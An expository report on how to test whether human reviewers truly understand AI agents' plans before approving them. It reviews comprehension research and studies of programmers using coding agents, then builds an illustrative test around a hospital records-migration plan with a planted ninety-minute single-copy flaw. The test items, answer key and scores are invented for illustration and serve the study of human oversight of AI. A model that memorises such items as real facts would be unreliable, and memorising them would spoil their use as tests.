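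The improvement shows that some students could work out from the text an answer they couldn't give from memory. A tester can look for this in a reviewer by asking an inference question with the plan hidden, then again with it open. If the answer changes from wrong to right, the reviewer may have forgotten a time in the plan, or may not have thought about the issue until asked. Asking the reviewer which they think it was could help. Only the second is worrying, because at work the reviewer would have had the plan open, but nobody would have asked the question.

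### Choosing an answer or writing one

In Hildenbrand and Wiley's study, students who took a true-false version scored higher than those who took the multiple-choice version, but they had a better chance of guessing right. Putting the chance rate (25% for multiple-choice, 50% for true-false) into the baseline formula makes the scores comparable.

| Format | Text hidden | Text in view | Text hidden, corrected for guessing | Text in view, corrected for guessing |
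|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice | 46% | 57% | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| True-false | 62% | 72% | 0.24 | 0.44 |

Correcting for guessing removes most of the difference between the formats. The correction is rough because it assumes that people who don't know an answer choose evenly among the options, but people tend to say "true" more often than "false".

Hildenbrand and Wiley describe a study by Brian Couch and colleagues that used sets of four statements in a real course exam. Students who only had to pick the one correct statement succeeded 67% of the time, while similar students who had to judge each statement as true or false succeeded 36% of the time. Guessing alone cannot explain this difference. A student can pick the best option without knowing what is wrong with the others. Likewise, a reviewer who picks "90 minutes" from a list of possible gaps may not know why "30 minutes" is wrong.

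In *Comparing Comprehension Measured by Multiple-Choice and Open-Ended Questions*, Ozuru, Briner and colleagues (2013) asked people to explain selected sentences while reading a short text. Afterwards, participants answered the same questions from memory in two formats, multiple-choice and in their own words. Scores on the open-ended version correlated with how well people had explained the sentences, while multiple-choice scores correlated with how much they already knew about the topic before reading. These correlations don't prove that changing the format changes what a person does, but they suggest that multiple-choice questions make experts even harder to score.

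Question format matters less for plain facts. *Stop Worrying about Multiple-Choice* compared the two formats on general-knowledge questions, such as the capital of Sweden, and concluded that they measure the same knowledge. Such questions leave little to work out. But the options in an inference question about a plan can show the reviewer where to look, just as the true-or-false sentences described earlier can.

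A tester who wants both kinds of evidence should ask the open question first and show the options afterwards, because seeing the options would reveal part of the answer. Hildenbrand and Wiley also found that students who had practised on multiple-choice inference questions did better on a later test with short written answers than students who had practised on true-false questions. A reviewer's score on later questions therefore partly reflects what they learned from the earlier ones.

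### How well people judge their own understanding

It would be much easier to ask reviewers whether they understand the plan. Researchers test this kind of judgment by having people read several texts, rate how well they understood each one, and take a test on each. They then look at every pair of texts and ask whether the one with the higher rating also has the higher test score. If C is the number of pairs that agree and D the number that disagree, the usual measure is:

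gamma = (C − D) / (C + D)

A gamma of 1 means the ratings put the texts in the right order, and 0 means they are no better than chance. In a 2007 review, John Dunlosky and Amanda Lipko put the average at about 0.27. At that level, the ratings order about 64 of every 100 pairs of texts correctly, compared with 50 for random ratings. A reviewer who says they understand tonight's plan better than yesterday's is therefore only somewhat more likely to be right than wrong.

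Gamma doesn't show whether people are overconfident, because someone can put texts in the right order and still rate all of them too highly. To study overconfidence, Bugg and McDaniel (2012) asked students to predict how they would do on questions about details and concepts. Some students had reread the passages, while others had written and answered their own questions. Those who had written conceptual questions were less overconfident about the conceptual part of the test than those who had reread, and they did better on it.

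In experiments that Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published in 2002, people rated how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, then lowered their ratings after writing out how the devices worked. A hospital that wants reviewers to rate their own understanding should therefore first have them explain part of the plan, such as why the wards are read-only during the replay. The explanation will usually be more informative than the rating.

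People also find it hard to tell which of two plans will work better. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, 126 people used plans written by AI models to answer maths and trivia questions. Before each question, they saw two plans and picked the one they thought would help them more. The researchers then gave them one of the two at random and recorded how accurately and quickly they answered.

The plan that most people preferred was more helpful for 52% of the maths questions and 56% of the trivia questions, compared with 50% expected by chance. People also didn't know which plan suited them personally, since they did about as well with the plan they had rejected as with the one they had picked.

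In one maths question, people had to find how many three-point shots a basketball player made per game. She scored 345 points in 15 games, with four free throws and five two-point shots in each game. Most people preferred a plan that involved working out totals for all 15 games and dividing at the end. The other plan was to divide the points by 15 at the start, which gives 23 per game. Subtracting 4 for the free throws and 10 for the two-point shots leaves 9, or three three-point shots. Everyone who used this plan got the answer right on the first try, compared with 30% of those who used the popular one. The researchers think people preferred the more familiar method.

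The researchers also gave the plans to an agent built on GPT-4o, which is closer to a reviewer's situation. People preferred the plan that helped the agent more on 55% of the maths questions and 49% of the trivia questions. Liking a plan therefore gives a reviewer little reason to think the agent will do well with it. These results don't measure understanding directly, because someone could understand both plans perfectly and still fail to foresee a bad search result or a slip in arithmetic. But they do rule out using people's preferences as a substitute for testing their understanding.

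### One ability or several?

Suppose a reviewer gets 90% of the recall questions right and 65% of the inference questions. The inference questions may be harder, so the gap alone doesn't show that the reviewer has a good textbase and a weaker situation model.

*Processing of expository and narrative texts by low- and high-comprehending children* found almost the same figures. Children correctly answered 90% of literal questions, 66% of questions that required connecting parts of the text, and 65% of those that required filling a gap from their own knowledge. Averages like these could come from one ability or two.

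To see how one would be enough, take the Rasch model, which Basaraba, Tindal and colleagues (2009), in *They Read, but How Well Do They Understand?*, used to compare the difficulty of different kinds of comprehension question. In its simplest form, each reader has a single ability, θ, and each question has a difficulty, b:

P(right answer) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A reader has a 90% chance of success when ability θ is 2.20 above difficulty b, and a 66% chance when it is 0.66 above. If inference questions are 1.54 units harder than literal ones, the model reproduces both of the children's averages with a single ability value. A reader whose ability is 1.54 units lower would get about 66% of the literal questions right and 29% of the inference questions. That reader is weaker overall, though the scores seem to show a special problem with inference.

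In 2013 members of the same group asked, in the title of another article, whether literal, inferential and evaluative comprehension "truly exist". Researchers have given different answers since the 1940s, mostly based on factor analysis, a method for examining how scores rise and fall together across people. If people who do well on literal questions nearly always do well on inference questions too, a single factor can account for both sets of scores.

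*Effects of Text Markers and Familiarity on Component Structures of Text-Based Representations* (Davis, 2006) reviews the debate over whether reading is one skill or several. Frederick Davis, a different Davis, found several separate skills in an influential 1941 dissertation. Others, including Robert Thorndike in 1973, reanalysed his data with slightly different methods and found only one. A third group proposed a hierarchy with specific skills at the bottom and one general skill at the top. Donald Spearritt's 1972 analysis distinguished four skills, but all except knowledge of word meanings were so closely related that existing tests seemed to measure largely one ability.

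The same data can support both answers because test scores contain a lot of noise, which makes correlations look weaker than they are. Suppose recall and inference scores have a correlation of 0.60, and each has a reliability of 0.65, meaning that 65% of the variation between people is real and the rest is noise. The estimated correlation between the underlying abilities is:

0.60 / √(0.65 × 0.65) = 0.92

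An analyst can test whether the correlation between the two abilities differs from 1 by fitting two models. One treats the abilities as identical, and the other lets their correlation take any value. The more flexible model always fits at least as well, so the analyst checks whether the improvement is larger than chance would explain. With a few dozen readers, the analyst usually can't distinguish a correlation of 0.92 from 1. With several thousand, the analyst may well find two separate abilities, even though they are almost the same.

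Keenan, Betjemann and Olson, in *Reading Comprehension Tests Vary in the Skills They Assess*, compared popular reading comprehension tests and found that they depended to different degrees on recognising written words and on understanding spoken language. So even if there is convincing evidence that one test measures a single factor, another test of "comprehension" may not measure the same thing.

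For the hospital, the question is whether the difference between a reviewer's two scores means anything. If both scores have reliability r and their correlation is c, the reliability of the difference is:

(r − c) / (1 − c)

With the figures above, the reliability of the difference is (0.65 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or 0.125. Only an eighth of the variation in the differences would be real, so the hospital shouldn't tell a reviewer that their inference lags behind their recall. If the correlation were 0.30, the reliability would be 0.50, which is still too low for an important decision about one person but good enough to suggest where they need practice. Longer tests would raise the reliability in both cases.

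### Why experiments can separate what factor analysis can't

Finding one general ability would not refute the distinction between textbase and situation model, because factor analysis uses only differences between people. Suppose three reviewers take a test on one plan, attend a briefing on how backups work, and then take an equally difficult test on another plan.

| Reviewer | Recall before | Inference before | Recall after | Inference after |
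|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 70% | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| C | 80% | 60% | 80% | 80% |

Recall and inference scores are perfectly correlated both before and after the briefing, so a factor analysis of either test would find a single ability. Yet the briefing raises every inference score by 20 points and leaves recall unchanged, so the two kinds of question can't depend on exactly the same thing. The factor analysis would not show this because the briefing helps everyone equally, leaving the differences between them unchanged.

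Davis looked for effects of this kind in an experiment with 236 ninth-graders, who read a short text and then rated how closely 11 of its concepts were related. Davis scored connections that belonged to the textbase separately from those that belonged to the situation model. Students whose text had clearer signals of its organisation got higher textbase scores, and students who read about a familiar topic got higher situation-model scores.

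Davis also used factor analysis to test how well a common factor explained each set of connections. The situation-model factor was stronger when the topic was familiar, but Davis found only limited evidence that the textbase factor was stronger when the text had clearer signals. The averages therefore gave a clearer result than the patterns of differences between students.

Schmalhofer and Glavanov's study of manual readers is another example. Readers who expected a programming task remembered less of what the manual said than those who expected to write a summary, but they did at least as well on the situation it described. A single overall ability can't easily explain both results.

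A hospital comparing two ways of presenting plans should therefore keep recall and inference scores separate, because a new format could improve one and not the other. Averaging over many reviewers also removes much of the noise. When the hospital is judging one reviewer, it can use their inference and what-if answers without subtracting anything. If the inference questions are harder, anyone of middling ability would show good recall and poor inference. A reviewer who keeps getting the harder questions right while forgetting the times and step numbers is much better evidence that recall and inference can differ within one person.

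## Recall and reasoning in people who worked with coding agents

Research on programming comes closest to testing people who approve AI plans. A program is an exact set of steps, like the records plan, and a coding agent can write one for a person who only has to accept it. Researchers have started asking such people questions about the code afterwards, some to test what they remember and others to test what they can work out.

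One important difference between code and a plan is that a programmer can test and repair a program, whereas the hospital moves its records only once. Most people in these studies were also trying to finish a task, not to judge whether a procedure was safe.

### How researchers test understanding of a program

*40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (Wyrich, Bogner and Wagner, 2022) catalogues 95 studies from 1979 to 2019 of how well people understand code. Many of the tasks in these studies have a counterpart for plans.

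| Task | Studies that used it | Closest equivalent for a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Answer comprehension questions | 33 | Recall or inference question |
| Work out a program's output | 26 | Inference question |
| Summarise the code | 22 | Explaining the plan in one's own words |
| Recall the code | 7 | Recall question |
| Find a bug | 7 | Planted flaw |
| Extend the code | 3 | Transfer question |
| Judge whether the code is correct | 1 | Approving or rejecting the plan |

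Only one study used the task most like a reviewer's job. Finding a bug is easier than reviewing in one respect, because someone asked to find a bug can assume there is one.

The term "comprehension questions" is also broad. Wyrich and colleagues point out that researchers often define understanding only by how they measure it, so two studies that both report "comprehension" may have measured different things. The individual questions in the newer studies of AI-written code are therefore worth examining.

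### Twelve questions about a game

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web game called zic-zac-zoe, a version of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board in which each player places two symbols per turn. The researchers randomly assigned each student one of two AI tools. One was an agent that edited the student's code directly. The other was a chatbot that had no access to the code and gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so its users had to write the program themselves or adapt the snippets. Students had 50 minutes, and nobody told them that questions would follow.

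They then answered six recall questions and six reasoning questions about their own code, which they could not see apart from any snippets in the questions. An AI model tailored the questions to each student's program. There were three questions of each of these types:

- **Names:** Which of these functions or page elements are in your code?
- **Own code:** Which of these two snippets, which do the same thing, is yours?
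- **Purpose:** What does this snippet do?
- **Change:** What would happen to the website if this snippet changed in a particular way?

| Type of question | Agent users | Chatbot users | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names (recall) | 70% | 79% | −9 points |
| Own code (recall) | 59% | 96% | −37 points |
| Purpose (reasoning) | 63% | 86% | −23 points |
| Change (reasoning) | 74% | 75% | −1 point |

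The differences for the first three types were statistically reliable. The one for change questions was not.

By far the largest difference was in recognising the surface form of code, which a reviewer hardly needs to remember. These questions asked participants to pick out their own code from two snippets that did the same thing. The agent users did little better than the 50% expected from guessing, although they had accepted the code less than an hour before. The chatbot users had typed or adapted their code, and they had less of it to remember. Their game logic files averaged 83 lines, compared with 125 for the agent users.

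People can sometimes recognise AI-written wrong answers by their style. To check for this, Balepur and colleagues had two students answer 12 recall questions about code they had never seen. The students got 38% right, where chance was 50%, so the wrong options were not obviously recognisable. But the check was small. If each student answered all 12 questions, together they got about 9 of 24 right, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 20% to nearly 60%.

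The reasoning questions, which displayed the relevant snippet, needed a baseline of this kind even more.

### Why the groups did equally well on change questions

One change question asked what would happen if the programmer renamed the game's status message in one file but not in the file that updates it. The message would never update. Another asked about removing the rule that centres the page, which would move the contents to the left. The last asked about changing the code that draws the board so that it skips the final row.

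Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy. Chatbot users got only 75% right, their lowest score on any question type, so the questions don't seem to have been easy in the usual sense. But students may have been able to answer them without knowing the program. Anyone who has learned basic web design can predict what happens when a page loses its centring rule. If students relied on that kind of knowledge, the questions measured general skill, which was similar in the two groups.

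General skill can't be the whole explanation, though, because chatbot users did much better overall on the purpose questions, which also displayed a snippet. One of those questions asked how a style rule selects the parts of a page it applies to, which is textbook knowledge. Perhaps chatbot users had picked up some of that knowledge while writing their own code.

The researchers also suggest that agent users understood how the website behaved but not how the code worked. All the students could preview and play their game, so an agent user might have had a reasonable situation model of the game but a poor memory of the code behind it. This would explain the scores on change questions, but the study had no separate test of what students knew about the game's behaviour.

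The nearly equal scores could also be partly due to chance. Based on the spread of the scores, a rough 95% interval for the one-point difference runs from 18 points in the chatbot users' favour to 16 points in the agent users' favour. So the agent users could really have been almost as far behind on change questions as on purpose questions.

The change questions were simple. Each changed one snippet and asked about its most direct effect. By contrast, if copying takes four and a half hours in the records plan, the reviewer has to work out how the delay affects the move to the new servers and then the erasure. The scores on change questions are therefore weak evidence that someone who accepts a plan without studying it could trace a delay through several steps.

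### Extending the code without the agent

Balepur and colleagues also gave the students a practical test, with 20 minutes to add a new way to win, colour the symbols and put in a reset button. Everyone could use only the chatbot, so the agent users now had to write code themselves.

Agent users started with better programs but did not extend them reliably better than chatbot users did. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate why. Having better code to start from raised the agent users' scores by 17.7 percentage points, and having lower comprehension reduced them by 20.4. The model left another 6.5 points in their favour unexplained:

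17.7 − 20.4 + 6.5 = 3.8 points

The comprehension questions seem to have measured something useful. Students who did better on them tended to extend their programs more successfully, even after adjusting for the quality of the original code and students' prior knowledge of web programming. But the researchers randomly assigned only the tools, so the link might exist because careful students both answer more questions correctly and write better extensions.

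The hospital would most want to know whether reasoning questions predict success better than recall questions do. The model can't show this because it used one comprehension score for all 12 questions.

How well the original game worked was a poor predictor of students' comprehension. Background knowledge and choice of AI tool together explained about 40% of the variation in comprehension scores, and adding the game's accuracy raised this only to 42%. Students' own ratings were a better predictor, as those who said they understood their code tended to score higher, but part of that relationship may reflect the difference between the two groups.

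### The same students with and without Copilot

Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) asked fifteen graduate students to add two similar features to an unfamiliar sports website with 3,818 lines of code. The students worked on the first feature without AI and on the second with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. After each feature, they answered eight questions in five categories, most of which would also work for a plan.

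| Category | What the questions asked | Points | Similar question about the records plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| System objective | What a group of functions is for | 2 | What are the log and the replay for? |
| Implementation | Which parts of the code would need changing | 2 | Which steps would need changing if the copying took an hour longer? |
| Bug | Where a described fault probably comes from | 4 | A dose changed at 23:30 is missing the next morning. Which step probably failed? |
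| Reverse engineering | What would happen without a piece of code | 4 | What would happen without step 3? |
| Open-ended | How several functions work together | 3 | How do the log, the copying and the replay work together? |

Copilot clearly helped the students finish the work. They passed an average of 7.2 of 13 automated tests with it, compared with 4.2 without it, and completed the first part of the task in half the time. Their comprehension scores did not improve, averaging 7.3 out of 15 with Copilot and 7.9 without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

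No category showed a reliable difference either. Scores on implementation and reverse engineering each fell by 6.7 percentage points with Copilot. The 15 students answered two questions in each category, so a fall of that size is equivalent to two answers out of 30.

Qiao and colleagues then examined whether students' gains in task performance with Copilot correlated with changes in their comprehension. For reverse engineering, which asks what would happen without a piece of code, the correlation was −0.57, so students whose performance improved more tended to get worse at answering. For implementation, which asks where a change belongs, the correlation was +0.50. Together these results would suggest that Copilot lets people learn where things are without learning how they work.

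Neither correlation remained significant after correction for testing five categories. With several tests, one may well look significant by chance. The researchers' correction multiplies the smallest of the five p-values by 5 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5), or about 11.4. This raised the p-value for reverse engineering from 0.026 to 0.297, far above the usual limit of 0.05.

The order of the conditions makes the results harder to interpret. Everyone worked without Copilot first, so by the time they used Copilot, they already knew the website and what kind of questions to expect. This could have raised their later scores and hidden some harm from Copilot, while tiredness could have lowered those scores and hidden a benefit. Fifteen people are also too few to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

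One student passed nine tests with Copilot but got none of the four points for reverse engineering, so someone can complete a good part of the work without being able to predict what the code does.

### Learning from code that an AI helped to write

The questions in these two studies were about the program people had just worked on. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, instead tested what people had learned about a tool they could use again. Fifty-two programmers wrote two short programs with Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once, which none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write both programs in full. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz on Trio without using AI.

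Those who had used AI averaged about 50% on the quiz, compared with 65% for the others, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The quiz included questions on debugging (finding and diagnosing errors), code reading (working out what a piece of code does), and concepts (the principles behind the library). The gap was largest for debugging and smallest for code reading.

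Shen and Tamkin think this is because both groups had read code during the task, but the group without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. The study was not designed to compare question types, so another study needs to confirm the difference. If it holds, a tester who asks only what each step does could miss much of what people fail to learn. Someone who reviews a plan by reading it once is also in a worse position than the programmers without AI, because they don't run into the plan's errors.

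Some people who used AI still scored well. Two people who had the assistant write their code and then asked it questions about the result averaged 86%, while four who had it write everything averaged 39%. These groups are far too small to prove that the questions helped, but they show that a person can accept AI-written code and still learn a good deal from it.

In an earlier version of the quiz, people could work out some answers by comparing questions, a weakness researchers also found in the SAT. Shen and Tamkin fixed this by spreading the questions over several pages.

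### Reading code with an AI's help

A reviewer might also ask an AI to explain a plan. The closest evidence comes from *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026), in which twenty students each read six pieces of code written by the researchers, with help from Google's Gemini on three of them. They then answered four multiple-choice questions about each piece without Gemini, but with the code still on the screen. They had to summarise the code, work out what it does when it runs, describe its structure and decide how to modify it.

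Students averaged 3.22 out of 4 with Gemini's help and 3.23 without it. They got full marks on 30 of the 60 pieces they had read with help and on 35 of the 60 they had read alone. With so many perfect scores, the quiz was too easy to reveal much of a difference. White and colleagues analysed only the combined score for the four types of question, so the results can't show whether Gemini helped with one type and harmed another.

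Response times on a second task did differ. Every few seconds, a small motor on the student's arm or shoulder vibrated, and the student pressed a button. Slower responses suggest that the main task is taking up more of a person's attention. Responses were 11.2% slower overall when students had Gemini's help. They were still 6.9% slower during the questions, when Gemini was no longer available, although students did not rate the work as any harder.

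White and colleagues suggest that the students formed a weaker model of the code while reading and had to work harder to answer the questions. They acknowledge that extra effort can also be a sign of deeper engagement. If their explanation is right, two reviewers with the same score on an easy test may not understand the plan equally well.

### Marking explanations against the code

Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, asked for explanations instead of using multiple-choice questions. Ten experienced developers used Copilot to add features to an unfamiliar golf competition website with about 67,000 lines of code. After each task, they explained how they had approached it, scored out of 3, and how their solution worked, scored out of 4.

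The markers compared each explanation of a solution with the code the developer had submitted. A developer who described how such features usually work would get little credit if their own code worked differently. The scale for solutions is easy to apply to plans. The answers in this table are invented.

| Points | Standard | Answer about the records plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Doesn't explain how it works | "It moves the records safely overnight." |
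| 1 | Gets a central mechanism wrong | "The agent erases the old copy once the backup is finished." |
| 2 | Makes an important error or covers only minor parts | "The wards go read-only for half an hour." |
| 3 | Explains the central mechanism correctly but covers little else | "The log records edits made during the copying, and the replay adds them to the new servers." |
| 4 | Explains several mechanisms and much of the whole | The previous answer, plus why the erasure has to come before the backup and how long that leaves only one full copy |

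The answer worth 1 point describes a safer plan than the real one. An experienced engineer might well give it after skimming the steps. Marking against the actual plan prevents a marker from giving this answer full marks just because it describes good practice.

The researchers combined each developer's scores on the first two tasks, for a maximum of 14, and compared the result with how many of 136 automated tests the developer's code passed. Eight of the ten developers were in the upper half of the group on both measures or in the lower half on both. One of the other two passed 112 tests but scored 0 for understanding, and said, "No understanding; I didn't really ..." The other passed 31 tests but scored 10 for understanding.

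The count of eight is somewhat uncertain, because two developers were each within one test of the dividing line. A developer scored 0 for the approach only if they described no action they had taken, after working with the agent for up to two hours. Such a score may reflect a very short answer as well as a lack of understanding, so a tester should ask at least one follow-up question before giving a reviewer no points.

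Three AI models marked the answers, and the majority decided each score. The researchers reviewed disagreements and revised the marking instructions until the models agreed well. This makes the scores more consistent, but the models can still make the same mistake.

### Which questions made a difference

Four of the studies compared work with different kinds of AI help, or with and without it. *Beyond the Prompt* had no comparison group.

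| Study | Where the difference was clearest | Where it was small or unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| Balepur and colleagues | Recognising one's own code, then explaining its purpose | Effect of a change |
| Qiao and colleagues (Copilot study) | None | All five categories |
| Shen and Tamkin | Debugging | Code reading |
| White and colleagues | None | Total score for four types of question |

None of the studies found people with intact recall but poor reasoning. Only Balepur and colleagues tested both in a way that allows a direct comparison. In their clearest contrast, agent users could hardly recognise their code but predicted the effects of changing it about as well as chatbot users did. However, agent users did worse at explaining the code's purpose, so their reasoning was not fully intact.

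Shen and Tamkin's result looks a little closer to the expected pattern, because people who had used AI fell furthest behind on debugging. But a code-reading question tests whether someone can follow the code in front of them, not whether they remember it.

One reason the pattern didn't appear may be that many agent users never read their code properly. People have to read a text before they can remember it without understanding it. In the zic-zac-zoe study, agent users accepted all of the agent's changes with a single click about half the time, and accepted them file by file only 14% of the time. Their recall scores were low, as you would expect if they had skipped much of the code.

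A reviewer can read all six steps of the records plan in a minute and will probably remember most of them. A recall test would show whether the reviewer had read the plan before approving it, but not whether they had noticed the ninety-minute gap. If the plan had several hundred steps, the reviewer might behave more like the agent users, and a few recall questions would quickly show whether they had read it.

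## Putting together a test for the reviewer of an AI plan

None of the programming studies tested people who were about to approve a plan, so a hospital that wants to test its reviewer has to design the test itself. The closest published design is in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). The paper proposes that auditors hold oral examinations at AI companies, where staff increasingly direct research that AI systems carry out. Staff would get short notice, so that they couldn't cram, and would have to explain what the work does and how it could fail. They could use AI tools to find a document but not to answer a question.

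### Choosing what to ask about

The tester starts from the list of dependencies and works out what the hospital would lose if each one failed, whether anyone would notice in time, and whether the hospital could undo the damage.

| Dependency | If it fails | Would anyone notice in time? | Can the hospital undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying has to finish before the erasure | The erasure destroys the uncopied records | Perhaps, if a ward can't find a patient after 01:30 | Not after 02:00 |
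| From 02:00 until the backup ends, everything depends on the new servers | A disk failure destroys the archive | Too late | No |
| The log has to start no later than the copying | Some early edits disappear | Probably not | Only before 02:00 |
| The wards must not edit until the replay ends | Some edits disappear | Probably not | Often not |
| The erasure has to free the disks before the backup | The backup doesn't fit | Yes, if the agent reports it | Yes, by running the backup again later |
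| The old copy receives no edits after the wards move | Going back to the old servers loses recent work | Perhaps | Yes, while the new servers still run |

The first four can cause the hospital to lose data permanently, so the tester writes at least two questions for each. If time is short, the tester should drop questions about disk space before questions about the log, even though disk space is easier to ask about.

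### The items and the answer key

Most of these items appeared earlier. Two recall questions are new, and so is the what-if question about a slow replay, because the earlier what-if questions didn't cover the replay. In the what-if questions, the agent does everything else at the planned times.

| Type | Item | Answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw | A sound plan, except that the log starts at 22:30 | Reject. Edits made before 22:30 to records already copied never reach the new servers. |
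| Planted flaw | The agent starts the backup at 02:00 and erases the old copy at 03:00 | Reject. The disks have no room for the backup until the erasure. |
| Sound plan | The backup goes to separate disks, and the erasure waits until it is complete | Approve |
| Decision | The records plan itself | Reject, or ask about other backups, because of the ninety minutes after 02:00 |
| Recall | When does the agent erase the old copy? | 02:00 |
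| Recall | When do the wards become read-only? | 01:00 |
| Recall | Where does the agent write the backup? | On the old servers' disks |
| Inference 1 | After the wards have moved, how long do the new servers hold the only full copy? | 90 minutes |
| Inference 2 | Could the erasure come after the backup? | No. The disks hold only one full copy. |
| Inference 3 | Why can't the wards edit during the replay? | An edit made then could miss the replay, and the agent would erase it at 02:00. |
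| Inference 4 | The agent copies a record at 23:00 and a nurse changes it at 00:30. When does the change reach the new servers? | Between 01:00 and 01:30 |
| Inference 5 | At 02:15, could the hospital rebuild its records from the log alone? | No. The log holds only changes made since 22:00. |
| Inference 6 | At 01:45, could the wards go back to the old servers without losing work? | Not if anyone has edited a record since 01:30 |
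| What-if | Copying takes 4 hours 30 minutes | The wards lack 22% of the records at 01:30, and the erasure destroys about 11%. |
| What-if | Copying takes 3 hours 45 minutes | The wards lack some records for 15 minutes, but the hospital loses none. |
| What-if | The replay takes 45 minutes | Until 01:45 the wards see some out-of-date records, and the replay may overwrite an edit they make. |
| What-if | Nobody edits a record all night | The log is unnecessary, but the 90-minute gap remains. |
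| Transfer | How could an airline that can never stop taking bookings use this method? | Repeat the replay until little is left, send new bookings to both sets of servers, and keep the later of two conflicting changes. |

The slow replay shows how much detail to expect in a good answer. By 01:30 the agent has replayed two thirds of the log. If edits arrive at a steady rate, those made after midnight are still missing. A nurse could open a record at 01:35, see the old dose because a colleague's 00:30 change is missing, and correct it. The replay might then reach a different edit to that record from 00:50 and overwrite the correction.

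The two flawed plans and the sound one should come first, before any question hints at a flaw. The tester rewrites them as plans to move the pharmacy's stock list or the appointments book, and mixes them into the reviewer's normal work over several weeks. The reviewer then gets the records plan, decides whether to approve it and gives reasons. The tester hides the plan during the recall questions and brings it back for the rest of the test.

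Reviewers should answer in their own words and explain each answer. The tester also needs to give the inference, what-if and transfer questions to engineers who haven't read the plan, as a baseline.

### Reading the scores

Three patterns of scores are likely to come up, and each has at least one explanation that has little to do with understanding.

| Scores | Likely explanation | Rival explanation | How to tell |
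|---|---|---|---|
| High recall, low inference | A good textbase and a poor situation model | The reviewer lacks one fact, such as that a half-written backup is useless | Supply the fact and ask a related question |
| Good inference, missed flaws | The reviewer can work things out but doesn't look for trouble unprompted | The reviewer noticed the flaws and thought them acceptable | Ask what the flaw would do, and whether they considered it |
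| Good what-if answers, poor recall | A good situation model, with the times left on the page | The reviewer knows server moves in general and barely read this plan | Use a version of the plan that needs the opposite answer |

*From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports scores that resemble the first two patterns. Twenty people who use AI agents at least weekly reviewed finished tasks in which either the agent or the person who wrote its instructions had made a mistake. In some sessions they had only a chat window with the agent's progress and results. In others they could also open a graph of the agent's steps and how they connect.

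| | Chat only | Chat and graph |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's main steps that people named | 78% | 94% |
| Questions about the process answered correctly | 57% | 82% |
| Sessions in which people recognised the failure | 7 of 23 | 15 of 23 |

With the chat alone, people could name most of the steps but recognised less than a third of the failures. In one task, the agent had to add new customer reviews to a spreadsheet that already held some. It carried out each step but never used the existing reviews to filter the new batch, so it added everything. None of the five people with the chat alone noticed the failure, while two of the six with the graph did.

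People often checked that something existed without checking that it was right. One participant saw three CVs in the folder and three rows in the results, and assumed the agent had assessed the CVs properly.

Every task in the comparison contained a mistake, so the graph may have made people better at finding mistakes, or it may only have made them more suspicious. They also judged finished work, not a plan.

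### How much six answers can prove

Suppose that a reader with a situation model answers an inference question correctly 85% of the time, and a reader without one does so 40% of the time. These rates are invented for illustration, and a real tester would have to measure them. Each right answer is then 0.85/0.40, or 2.125, times as likely from a reader with a model. Each wrong answer is only 0.15/0.60, or 0.25, times as likely. If the answers are independent, the tester multiplies these figures together:

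likelihood ratio = 2.125^(right answers) × 0.25^(wrong answers)

The result still has to be combined with how common good understanding is among reviewers in the first place.

| Right answers out of 6 | Evidence for a model | Chance of a model, if half of reviewers have one | Chance of a model, if one in five has one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 92 to 1 | 99% | 96% |
| 5 | 11 to 1 | 92% | 73% |
| 4 | 1.3 to 1 | 56% | 24% |
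| 3 | 1 to 7 | 13% | 4% |

A score of four out of six is almost no evidence of whether the reviewer has a model. If the hospital set the pass mark at five, 4% of readers without a model would pass and 22% of readers with one would fail. Because so many readers with a model would fail, the hospital should give a reviewer who fails another set of questions before drawing any conclusion.

The calculation exaggerates the evidence when questions are related. Inference questions 1 and 2 both depend on knowing what is on the old servers' disks, questions 3 and 4 on understanding the replay, and questions 5 and 6 on knowing what the hospital could fall back on. If the answers in each pair were always both right or both wrong, the test would contain only three independent questions, and six right answers would favour a model by 2.125³, or about 10 to 1. For a real test, the ratio is probably between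 10 and 92 to 1.

A total can also hide a dangerous mistake. A reviewer might get five questions right but wrongly believe the backup is ready to use as soon as it starts. The total would be 11 to 1 in favour of a situation model, but that model would be wrong about the most dangerous part of the night. Bodkin and colleagues propose that a single critical gap in knowledge should be enough for a fail. The hospital could do the same by deciding in advance which answers a reviewer must get right, whatever their total.

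Bodkin and colleagues also examine teams, and require only that somebody on the team can answer each important question. The hospital could let a database engineer and a ward manager approve the plan together. The tester would then have to check that the two had talked, because the ninety-minute gap is easy to miss when one person reads step 5 and another reads step 6.

### Who knows the right answers?

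A careful person can work out the answer key for a six-step plan. But if an agent proposes three hundred steps on systems the tester has never used, the tester may understand the plan no better than the reviewer does. When the two disagree, the reviewer may be right and still lose marks.

A tester in that position can get answers from a simulation, a formal model, independent experts or another AI. Any of these could still be wrong about the records plan.

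| Source of the key | A question it suits | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation or replay | What happens if the copying takes 4 hours 30 minutes? | Nobody edits records in the simulation, so a late log appears harmless |
| Formal model | Is there a moment with only one full copy? | The model counts the backup as complete when it starts |
| Independent experts | Is a half-written backup any use? | They assume that the hospital has other backups, because most hospitals do |
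| Another AI | Any of these, quickly | It overlooks the same gap as the AI that wrote the plan |

### Answers from simulation and replay

If a question specifies that the agent keeps to its schedule, the tester can run the steps as a script on a small test system. Running it with a thousand invented records and a slow enough copying speed would confirm that the erasure destroys about 11% of them.

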